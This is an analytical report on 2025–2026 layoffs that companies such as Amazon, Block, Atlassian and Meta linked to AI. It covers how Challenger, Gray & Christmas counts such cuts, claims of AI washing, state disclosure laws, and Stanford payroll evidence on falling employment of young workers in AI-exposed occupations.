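# AI Layoff Claims in 2026 and the Decline of Entry-Level Jobs

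## The 2026 layoffs and the argument about entry-level jobs

Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have disagreed since then about how it will affect employment, and for three years they argued mostly over forecasts. Then, between October 2025 and April 2026, Amazon, Block, Atlassian and Meta announced a total of about 44,000 job cuts, and executives or the press linked each company's cuts to AI. An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer, or a tracker reading the employer's statement, gives AI as a reason.

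Some commentators replied that layoffs are the wrong thing to watch, because AI has so far had little effect on people who already have jobs and a large effect on people looking for their first one. A firm that expects to need fewer juniors can simply stop hiring them. The worry is that people who never get a first job won't learn the skills it would have taught them, leaving too few experienced workers some years later.

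### What the four companies announced

The first of these layoffs came at Amazon, where Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, told staff on 28 October 2025 that the company would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. Her message, which Amazon published, gives mostly organisational reasons: fewer layers of management, less bureaucracy and more resources for the company's biggest bets. She mentions AI near the end, when explaining why a company that is doing well would cut jobs. She called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and concluded that Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. Readers had reason to focus on that line, because in June the chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said he expected generative AI to shrink the corporate workforce within a few years, as Fortune (2025) reported. An Amazon spokesperson then said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority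 of the cuts, in a statement reproduced in techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*.

Amazon announced a second round of about 16,000 job cuts in January 2026. In the accompanying message, Galetti repeated the points about layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI (Amazon, 2026). The two rounds total about 30,000 jobs. DW put Amazon's worldwide staff at more than 1.5 million, most of them in warehouses, so the cuts amount to about 2% of all employees but a much larger share of office workers.

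Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, was far blunter. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told staff in a post on X that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, according to Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026). Dorsey wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, Associated Press, 2026). American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* noted that he called 2025 a strong year and predicted that other companies would reach the same conclusion. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning.

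Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software, followed on 11 March with about 1,600 job cuts, roughly 10% of its staff. Management said it wanted to fund more investment in AI and in sales to large customers, and to reach steady profitability sooner (Atlassian, 2026). It also said that its approach was not "AI replaces people", but that it would be disingenuous to pretend that AI doesn't change the mix of skills or the number of roles.

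On 23 April, Meta confirmed a leaked memo in which its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff that the company would lay off 10% of them, some 8,000 people, on 20 May. She said the cuts would help Meta run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making" (Ruwitch, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026). She probably meant investments in AI, since Meta was building AI data centres and had forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for the year, almost double the figure for 2025. Two days before the layoffs, the company moved 7,000 of its remaining workers into new groups working on AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

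A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) described Atlassian, Block and several other firms as evoking AI without outright blaming it. That description fits Atlassian but not Block, whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, blamed AI in his opening paragraph. The companies' reasons also differed. Dorsey's was that AI tools let fewer people do the work, while Gale's was that Meta needed the money for something else. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, makes this distinction in the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026): some cuts follow from higher productivity, while others help fund AI, and nothing has yet replaced the workers lost to the second kind. Whether either reason is the true one is also disputed, since Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traces Block's restructuring back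 to 2024, and The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* reports that Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January.

Two details in these announcements matter for beginners, and neither made many headlines. Atlassian listed graduates among the people it had tried to keep, so its layoffs probably fell more on experienced staff. Meta laid off 8,000 people and also decided not to fill 6,000 open positions. Those vacancies made up more than two in five of the 14,000 jobs it gave up, but they don't appear in any count of layoffs.

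### The argument about first jobs

In March 2026 a commentary in Mint, an Indian business daily, argued that the layoff announcements hid a decline in the creation of first jobs, which meant firms were training fewer beginners. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter essay of 13 March, proposed that the first sign of AI in the labour market may be a drop in entry-level hiring. It relies on an estimate that entry into the occupations most exposed to AI by workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 14% since 2022. A Yale Insights article, summarised in Wake Forest University's *The Real Job Destruction from AI is Hitting Before Careers Can Start* (2026), calls this pattern a "big freeze", in which firms slow recruitment and use AI to get more out of the staff they have.

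The argument has understandably found an audience in India. A month before the commentary, Mint's *AI brings moderation in entry-level hiring* (2026) reported on an OpenAI-supported study by an Indian research council, which found that firms adopting AI were moderating their hiring, mainly at entry level. Pokharna (2026), in *AI and the vanishing first job*, explains that most Indians work in farming, building, transport or shops, where AI does little. But the country's route into the middle class has run through software services, customer support and back-office work, where firms hired fresh graduates in large numbers and trained them. Pokharna thinks these firms may never lay people off, but may make job offers more slowly.

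Taken apart, the argument has five premises, the last of which is really a conclusion from the others:

1. Layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs.
2. Entry-level hiring has fallen.
3. AI is a cause of the fall.
4. First jobs are where people learn the skills of an occupation.
5. So fewer first jobs now mean fewer skilled workers later.

Many people accept some of these claims and reject others. Announcements can make AI's effect look too large, when a company credits AI with a cut it would have made anyway, or too small, when a company reduces its recruiting because of AI and announces nothing. Gal stresses the first problem and the writers on first jobs stress the second, and both can be right, even about the same company in the same year.

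The concern about skills holds even if AI did not cause the fall in junior hiring. Gal lists other pressures on technology firms at the time, including over-hiring during the pandemic boom and investors' demands for better margins. Even if these explain the whole fall, the people who did not get a first job are just as untrained. But the cause does affect how long the problem should last and what anyone ought to do about it. Firms that over-hired eventually work through the surplus and start recruiting again, whereas hiring will not recover in this way if software has permanently taken over juniors' tasks.

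Commentators mostly describe learning on the job as a bargain between employers and juniors. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* says employers got affordable labour for repetitive but necessary work, while juniors got training and a path upwards. AI is good at the repetitive work, so employers lose their reason to keep the bargain. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, adds that firms have developed their own managers this way, and that leaders who automate junior tasks without replacing the learning may save time now but cause problems later.

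The step to a future shortage of experienced workers is the most speculative of the five, because it concerns people who would be experienced in the 2030s. It holds only if the fall in hiring lasts, no one trains beginners by another route, and employers still want about as many experienced workers as they do today. The industry experts interviewed in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026), a report from the Singaporean broadcaster on India's software firms, included the second condition in their prediction, saying that a shortage could follow unless companies and universities do more to develop young people.

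### How first jobs can disappear without layoffs

The claim that layoff counts don't capture the effect rests on the fact that a firm's employment changes by the number of people it hires minus the number who leave. Statisticians call these departures separations. They include quits, retirements, dismissals and layoffs, and in ordinary times layoffs are not the most common kind. The hiring rate and the separation rate are the numbers of workers who join and leave in a period, each as a share of employment.

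A firm can cut entry-level jobs without announcing any layoffs. Suppose 100 people voluntarily leave a firm of 1,000 each year, and the firm replaces them with 60 beginners and 40 experienced workers. If management then decides it needs fewer juniors and hires only 20 beginners along with the usual 40 experienced workers, the firm ends the year with 960 employees. It has laid nobody off, but its entry-level hiring has fallen by two thirds.

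A second firm starts from the same position and also wants to shrink to 960 people by the end of the year, but it does so by laying off 40 established employees while recruiting as before.

| | Ordinary year | Firm that cuts hiring | Firm that lays people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave of their own accord | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Laid off | 0 | 0 | 40 |
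| Experienced people hired | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Beginners hired | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Staff at the end | 1,000 | 960 | 960 |

Both firms shrink by 4%. Only the second would make the news, though it has eliminated no entry-level jobs. Ranking the firms by layoffs would wrongly suggest that the second did more harm to beginners.

The loss also builds up. If the first firm keeps hiring 60 people a year while 100 leave, it will have 800 employees after five years without laying anyone off. Over that time it will have given 100 people their first job instead of 300.

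Entry-level hiring can also fall when the firm does not want to shrink. Suppose its employees grow nervous and stay put, so that only 60 leave in a year instead of 100. The firm then needs only 60 recruits to stay at 1,000 employees, and hiring drops by 40% even though it has cut no positions. If it fills the openings with experienced people first, the whole drop falls on beginners. A fall in entry-level hiring therefore does not by itself show that employers want fewer workers, let alone that AI is the reason.

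The same accounting applies to whole economies. The Irish Times (2026) reported in August that redundancies in the United States and Britain were not unusually high, and that first-time claims for American unemployment benefit had fallen in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969. The article also described dramatic falls in hiring in the entry-level occupations most exposed to AI. Both can be true if many employers resemble the firm in the middle column. Benefit claims are an especially poor measure of how beginners are faring, because Americans who have never held a job generally cannot make one.

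### Which jobs count as entry-level

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience in the occupation. Hardly any large datasets record this directly, so researchers use whatever stand-in is available. Their choice affects their results more than most news reports indicate.

Some studies use age, usually 22 to 25, as a stand-in for entry-level status. Using payroll records, Stanford economists found a 16% relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, a figure that CareerForce, Minnesota's public jobs service, cites from the November 2025 version of their study. Other studies count job advertisements. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites the research firm Revelio Labs' finding that postings for entry-level jobs in the United States fell 35% in 18 months. Others count recent graduates. By that measure, big technology companies cut their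 hiring of beginners by more than half in three years, according to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire that appear in Slashdot's *Entry-Level Tech Workers Confront an AI-Fueled Jobpocalypse*. These figures measure employment, advertisements and hiring, for different employers over different periods, although people quote them as if they were rival estimates of one quantity.

Counting hires by age misses some beginners and includes some experienced workers. It leaves out a nurse who retrains as a programmer at 35 but includes a 25-year-old programmer with four years' experience. In the earlier example of a firm of 1,000, suppose that 45 of the 60 beginners and 10 of the 40 experienced recruits are under 26. A researcher with only dates of birth would count 55 young hires. Suppose that after the cut, 15 of the 20 beginners are under 26 and the figures for experienced recruits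 are unchanged. The researcher would then count 25 young hires, a fall of 55%, while first jobs have fallen by 67%.

Employment in a young age band also falls quickly when firms freeze hiring, even if no young worker loses a job. Workers leave the band when they turn 26, whether or not they leave the firm, so everyone now in it will have left it within four years, and only new recruits can replace them. A similar effect may explain why Infosys, the Indian software firm, has an older workforce than it did. *AI Doesn't Take Toilet Breaks, It Doesn't Spend Money Either* (Kaul, 2026) reports that the share of its employees under 30 fell from 60% to 51% in four years.

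Employers choose their own job titles, so a firm can drop the word "junior" from its advertisements and go on hiring the same people, or keep the word and ask for three years' experience. Counting jobs by the experience their advertisements ask for comes closer to the definition, but employers may not hire people with the experience they asked for. One advertisement can also cover a single vacancy or fifty, and graduates recruited on campus may never have answered one. The content of entry-level jobs changes too. Greathouse cites a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, an American body, in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share of the previous autumn. A job that requires these skills may still be open to people without experience, but not to everyone who could have got it a year earlier.

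The other term that needs care is AI exposure, an estimate of how far an occupation's tasks can be done, or are being done, with AI. According to Gal's summary of research from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, computer programmers are the most exposed, followed by customer service representatives and data entry workers. AI may be used for far fewer tasks than it could do. The same research, from March 2026, found that people still did most of the tasks open to automation largely without AI. Exposure also doesn't show that any employer has replaced workers with AI. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and Greathouse notes that it expected most of those jobs to change rather than disappear. Goldman Sachs addressed a narrower question and estimated that about 2.5%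 of American jobs would be at risk if employers used AI for everything it could then do.

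## What layoffs attributed to AI can and cannot show

The first premise, that layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, is mostly right. American news reports usually take their count of jobs lost to AI from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. The firm records the reasons employers give for cutting jobs, but employers may have other reasons they don't mention. Job cuts also reveal little about how many beginners an employer hired.

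### How Challenger counts job cuts

Each month, researchers at Challenger, Gray & Christmas use public statements and government filings to count the job cuts that U.S. employers have announced, according to HR Dive (2025). They sort the cuts by industry, place and reason. AI has been one of the listed reasons since 2023, alongside older ones such as closings, restructuring and lost contracts, according to the firm's *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026).

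Assigning a reason to job cuts takes judgement, as two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July show. Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after it adopted new software. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. Because the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for employers that blame new technology but only allude to AI. The AI total therefore leaves out cuts at a hospital that had already adopted the software but includes those at Visa, where the change was at least partly still to come.

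Challenger attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives Challenger's figure for the first eleven months of 2026, and *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's release for November, gives the total for all reasons.

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
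| 2025, January to November | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| 2026, January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose faster than the number of cuts attributed to AI. That number rose 2.6-fold, while total cuts fell 41%, largely because the 2025 figure includes almost 294,000 cuts that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency made to the federal workforce and its contractors. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%.

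The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 7,624 cuts in January and 38,579 in May, then for fewer than 9,000 in August, September and October combined. In November they blamed it for about 21,000. That was 28% of the month's cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The figures fell over the summer even though AI did not become less capable. A few large companies can greatly raise or lower a month's total, and they announce cuts when it suits their budgets and investors.

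A bigger problem is that employers have changed how they talk about AI. In the first half of 2025, HR Dive reported, Challenger counted only 75 cuts that employers explicitly attributed to AI and about 20,000 that they attributed to technology more broadly. By the end of the year, the totals were 54,836 for AI and 20,219 for "technological update". Nearly all of the year's AI-attributed cuts therefore came in the second half, when the vaguer category barely grew. Some of that may reflect better software, but it looks a lot like companies saying "AI" where they had previously said "technology".

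Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Fortune (2024) that the AI count was "certainly undercounting", because a company that mentioned AI got bad headlines for a month. By July 2026 he thought companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it", since naming it can win over investors. If he is right, the count was too low in its first two years and may now be too high, so its year-to-year growth is the least reliable part of the data.

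### Jobs that disappear without entering the count

CME Group (2026), the financial exchange company, warns that the Challenger figures don't separate cuts due next month from cuts due years away, or layoffs from attrition, where a company doesn't replace people who leave. It also warns that the figures omit jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period.

In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies led all industries that month with 16,807 announced cuts, some of which may be four years off. Layoffs can also come in small batches. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) describe a warning from the jobs website Glassdoor about "forever layoffs", a steady series of cuts that newspapers mostly don't notice.

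Even a perfect count of layoffs would miss posts left empty after someone quits and vacancies that companies cancel. Companies rarely publish the number of vacancies they cancel, but Meta did. It had nearly 79,000 employees, according to Fortune (2026), and had intended to fill the 6,000 open roles it cancelled, according to Michigan Public (2026). Leaving aside ordinary departures, Meta would have grown to about 85,000 employees but would now shrink to about 71,000. That is a cut of 16% from its planned workforce, compared with the 10% reported in headlines.

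A count of "job cuts" could in principle include vacancies as well as layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April does not name Meta, so the 33,361 technology cuts it lists for the month might include 8,000 of the company's jobs, or 14,000 if vacancies are counted.

For someone looking for a first job, the 6,000 openings Meta withdrew matter more than the layoffs. It is unknown how many of them a beginner could have got. If it was a quarter, Meta withdrew 1,500 first jobs that don't appear in the layoff figures. Those figures also don't show that Meta staffed its new AI groups with existing employees, when a growing company might have advertised some of those positions.

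### The case that AI is a pretext

AI washing means presenting job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. A chief executive who credits AI with the cuts can appear visionary instead of admitting the mistake of hiring too many people in 2021. Andy Challenger said of AI in February 2026 that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it".

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that people should read past the headline when companies attribute layoffs to AI. Companies often write that they expect AI to cover the work, which means it hasn't done so yet, and he thinks they write it because investors want to hear it. He said that decades ago companies could lift their share prices by announcing layoffs, until investors realised that many never happened.

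Block's shares rose by more than 20% after its announcement. That fits this account but is limited evidence for it. Cutting more than 40% of staff after a strong year saves a great deal of money whatever the reason, and investors may have been responding only to the savings.

The Challenger totals are better evidence. In 2023 and 2024 combined, employers blamed AI for fewer than 17,000 job cuts. In the first eleven months of 2026 they blamed it for more than 142,000, yet total cuts for all reasons were lower than in the same months of 2024. If AI had added 142,000 cuts to the usual number, the total should have gone up. Cuts for other reasons may have fallen by at least as much over the same period, but employers relabelling ordinary cuts as AI cuts would produce the same pattern without that coincidence.

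Some cuts that the press linked to AI probably had little to do with it. Andy Challenger said that Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January appeared to result more from over-hiring and removing management layers than from new technology. His firm can't have counted all 16,000 as AI cuts, because its AI total for the month was 7,624.

Other cuts help to pay for AI, as Gal noted, and the AI category has included these from the start. Fortune reported that some of the first 4,600 cuts in the category came from companies whose AI had replaced tasks, and others from companies that wanted to free up money to hire people with AI experience. By 2026, companies were spending much more on AI. Andy Challenger said in April that, whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". This is the most likely explanation for Meta's cuts. Calling them AI washing would be a little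 unfair, since Meta was spending the money on AI, but cuts made for this reason are not evidence of what AI can do.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also disputed that AI is directly responsible for many of these layoffs. Ofonagoro, in *Tech Companies Cut 33,000 Jobs in April Amid AI Spending Push*, paraphrases him as saying that companies often have deeper business reasons and use AI as a smokescreen. Altman has an interest in denying that his products put people out of work, but he also benefits if customers believe that they could, so it is not obvious which way he is biased.

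### The case that the layoffs are partly real

An executive can benefit from blaming layoffs on AI and still be telling the truth. Andy Challenger noted in July that blaming AI also puts off current staff and people the company may later want to recruit. Some companies evidently accept that risk, and some of them may do so because AI really did change how many people they need.

Jack Dorsey claimed that AI tools let a much smaller company do Block's work. This is a strong claim, and it can be tested. If he is right, Block should keep its products running and improving without quietly rehiring people or passing the work to contractors. He also said that 2025 had been a strong year, which rules out a collapse in sales as the reason for the layoffs. But Block may have had too many employees to begin with, and it had been restructuring since 2024.

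Atlassian, which wanted money for AI and sales, claimed only that AI changes the roles a company needs. That claim is hard to prove wrong because it would fit almost any reorganisation. Atlassian also had an ordinary reason to cut costs after its shares lost half their value. Its account is the more believable of the two, mainly because the company claimed so little. But a tally with a single row for AI doesn't distinguish a company that says software does the work from one that says it needs the money. Under the rule that put Visa in that row, both companies could be counted there.

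Direct evidence of AI taking over work is thin and often disputed. The Montefiore case involves 12 nurses, and the two sides disagree about what happened. In Challenger's data up to July 2026, the only health care cuts attributed to AI were 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth company. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, went further than most companies in cutting jobs because of AI, then slowed down after deciding it had gone too far, according to HR Dive. But that was in May 2025, and AI models have improved so much since then that Klarna's retreat is weak evidence about what AI can take over now.

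Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, sees no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers on a large scale, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is evidence against the more alarming stories, but a few thousand replaced workers at a handful of companies would not show up in national figures, so claims like Dorsey's could still be true.

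### Who lost their jobs

Very little is known about how senior the workers in these layoffs were. Challenger's tables divide job cuts by industry, state and reason, but not by age or experience. Giella writes that AI-driven layoffs are prominent among entry-level positions, but the totals in her article aren't enough to confirm this.

The companies' own statements mostly suggest that the cuts did not fall mainly on entry-level workers. Amazon said it was removing layers of management, which suggests that many of the people who left were well past their first job. Atlassian tried to keep its graduates. Block cut so many jobs that the layoffs almost certainly affected employees at every level.

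A full breakdown would still not measure the loss of first jobs, because layoff notices don't cover people who were never hired. A 24-year-old programmer laid off after two years loses her income but keeps her training, while the person the company would have hired after her never gets that training.

### Official attempts to record AI as a reason

Larger American employers must give notice of a mass layoff under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, and several states, including New York, have their own versions. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it are asked to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the following year or so and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR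 Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) names Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them.

For Amazon, the unticked box agrees with its spokesperson's statement that AI was not behind most of the cuts. But a count of zero across 160 companies is hard to believe, given that employers nationwide were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of cuts over much the same period. National Law Review suggests that employers may not know whether they have to answer, because New York never amended the law itself. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only reason for the cuts or just one of several. Ticking a box on a state form also does nothing to impress investors, so a company can have good reason to play up AI to shareholders and still leave it out of a filing with the labour department.

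Other governments are trying firmer rules, too recently for any results:

- Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026. Giella reports that it extends layoff notices to cover whether a reduction is connected to AI or other technological change.
- California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September. It requires extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the existing penalties and size thresholds alone, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). It starts in July 2027, and the state must then publish quarterly totals.
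- In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025 and a House version followed in June 2026, but it remains a bill.

Most of these rules, like the Challenger count, miss reductions in hiring because they cover only layoffs. A New York bill that both houses of the state legislature passed in June 2026 would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its supporters were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Another proposal that National Law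 Review described in May would have covered positions left unfilled because of AI, which is the kind of information Meta volunteered.

Reporting rules could also make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape.

### What a false label would prove

Proof that a company had wrongly blamed AI for layoffs would not show whether it had also stopped recruiting graduates, or why. If the layoffs were really a correction of earlier over-hiring, the company might have stopped recruiting graduates because it had too many staff. It might also have stopped because AI now did the graduates' work, even though AI had not caused the layoffs among older employees, or it might have gone on recruiting graduates as before.

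Even when a company correctly attributes layoffs to AI, they don't show that its entry-level hiring has fallen. An insurer could replace experienced claims handlers with software and still hire its usual number of trainees elsewhere in the business.

So neither the 142,393 cuts nor proof that a company was AI washing shows how beginners are doing. Proof of AI washing is a reason to distrust executives' explanations for a hiring freeze, since the same people have the same motives to credit AI. Payroll records can show whether young people are getting fewer jobs without relying on anyone's explanation.

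## Payroll evidence on young workers in AI-exposed occupations

The best-known payroll study in this debate, by Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Its title refers to the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of gas, since young workers may feel the effects of AI before others do.

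In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, released a year after the first version of August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) calculate that employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they let more go. The economists describe what happened to employment and do not claim to have measured how much of it AI caused.

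### The ADP sample

ADP runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The study uses only the firms that appear in ADP's records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which economists call a balanced panel. Without this rule, employment would seem to jump whenever ADP won a large client. The panel covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, all of them full-time and under 70. A smaller panel goes back to January 2018 so the economists can study the years before ChatGPT.

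The payroll records include each worker's year of birth and usually a job title. ADP's researchers have matched more than 7,000 standard titles to the government's occupation codes, so researchers can count, for example, customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 month by month. Government surveys are too small for this. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate, includes between 23 and 48 software developers in that age group in a typical month.

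### How the study measures exposure

The main measure of AI exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate how susceptible each task in a government database of occupations was to automation by a language model. They used human ratings as a check. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors turn these ratings into a score for each occupation and sort the occupations into five groups.

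The least exposed group includes warehouse labourers, hotel housekeepers and home health aides. Nurses and lorry drivers are in the middle. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists and chief executives.

Each group contains about a fifth of the occupations, but the groups differ widely in employment. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public website that updates the study's main results, the most exposed group accounted for 38.3% of employment in November 2022 and the least exposed for 6.4%. The two most exposed groups, which are the "AI-exposed occupations" discussed here, together accounted for about 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample.

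The second measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, is based on what people ask Claude to do, whereas GPT-4's ratings are estimates of what AI could do. The index gives the share of conversations that relate to each occupation's tasks and sorts those conversations into automation use, where Claude does a task in a worker's place, and complementary use, where it helps a worker do the task.

### Where the 19% comes from

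Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. The table scales these figures to a starting total of 1,000 young workers.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | −11% |
| Three less exposed groups | 430 | 473 | +10% |
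| All | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |

If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 627 young workers in June 2026. They had 507, or 81% of that number (in index numbers, 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The 19% gap is the kept-pace shortfall.

Of the 120-job shortfall in the table, 63 jobs come from a fall in employment in the exposed occupations. The other 57 are jobs that would have existed if those occupations had grown like the rest. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

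Even the 63 did not necessarily lose a job. Most of the workers counted in 2022 had aged out of the group by June 2026, so the comparison shows only that fewer people in their early twenties held these jobs then than in 2022.

The calculation could also overstate the harm. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a restaurant job instead, she widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the less exposed ones. In the extreme case, all 43 extra workers in the less exposed occupations would be people like her. Those occupations would not have grown without them, so the right comparison for the exposed ones would be zero growth, and the shortfall would be 63 jobs, or 11%. The true shortfall is presumably between this figure and the original estimate, since at least some of the growth in nursing and warehouse work would have happened anyway.

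### Why the versions report different figures

The figures 13%, 16% and 19% come from successive versions of the study. The first two measure something different from the third, so together they don't show that the gap grew, though people sometimes quote them that way.

| Version | Data up to | Estimate with firm controls | Kept-pace shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% (calculated later) |
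| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 7% and 11% | 19% |

The 13% and 16% figures came from regressions that compare more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. The November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) described its regression as "controlling for firm-level shocks". If a firm loses a big customer and cuts young staff equally across more and less exposed jobs, the cut does not affect the estimate. The kept-pace shortfall compares two totals without this correction.

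Only the 15% and the 19% can therefore show a trend, and they do. The shortfall grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

The regression results look weaker in the 2026 revision, for which the economists improved the way they link occupations to exposure scores and filled in many missing job titles. Under the loosest rules about which firms to include, young workers' employment fell by about 7% in the most exposed group and 11% in the second most exposed, each relative to the least exposed group. Under the stricter rules used in August 2025, the estimated decline for the most exposed group is about 5%, less than half the earlier estimate, and could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at about 12%.

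The economists switched to a simpler headline measure in the same revision in which their old one weakened. Their reason is fair: the simple measure requires no modelling choices. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published with the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the weakening raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how far the results apply outside the sample. But the simple measure lacks the old one's firm controls, so some of the 19% could reflect a few bad years at firms that happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs.

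### Which workers fell behind

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the study does not support the claim that AI has caused mass unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Many possible explanations for the decline among young workers, such as a slump in demand for accounting or software, ought to have hurt a 40-year-old accountant as well as a 23-year-old one.

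The economists also compared the most and least exposed groups, using firms with records since 2018. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed group. Among those aged 26 to 30 it was about 5 points lower, which could be due to chance, and among older workers there was little difference. In the larger panel that starts in 2021, the gap for workers aged 26 to 30 was 7 points and statistically significant. The gap seems to narrow gradually over the late twenties.

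The pattern is clearest among software developers and customer service representatives, where employment has fallen for the youngest workers and grown for experienced ones. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, employment has grown most for the youngest. Computer occupations and technology firms do not account for the whole result. When the economists exclude all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed groups stays at 19 points in the larger panel, and when they exclude technology firms, it shrinks only to 17. They also tried five other measures of AI exposure, and employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% on each.

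This evidence does not show that AI caused the gap. The gap remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, but controlling for education cuts it roughly in half. Exposed and less exposed occupations were also already following different trends before ChatGPT was released.

### Fewer hires or more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hiring and departures separately. Their study is the most direct test so far of the claim that AI's effect on beginners doesn't appear in layoff counts.

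A hire is counted when a worker appears on a firm's payroll who was not on it the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. The hiring rate is the number of hires over twelve months divided by the number of workers in the same age and exposure group a year earlier. The separation rate is calculated the same way, and both rates are compared with their 2019 levels.

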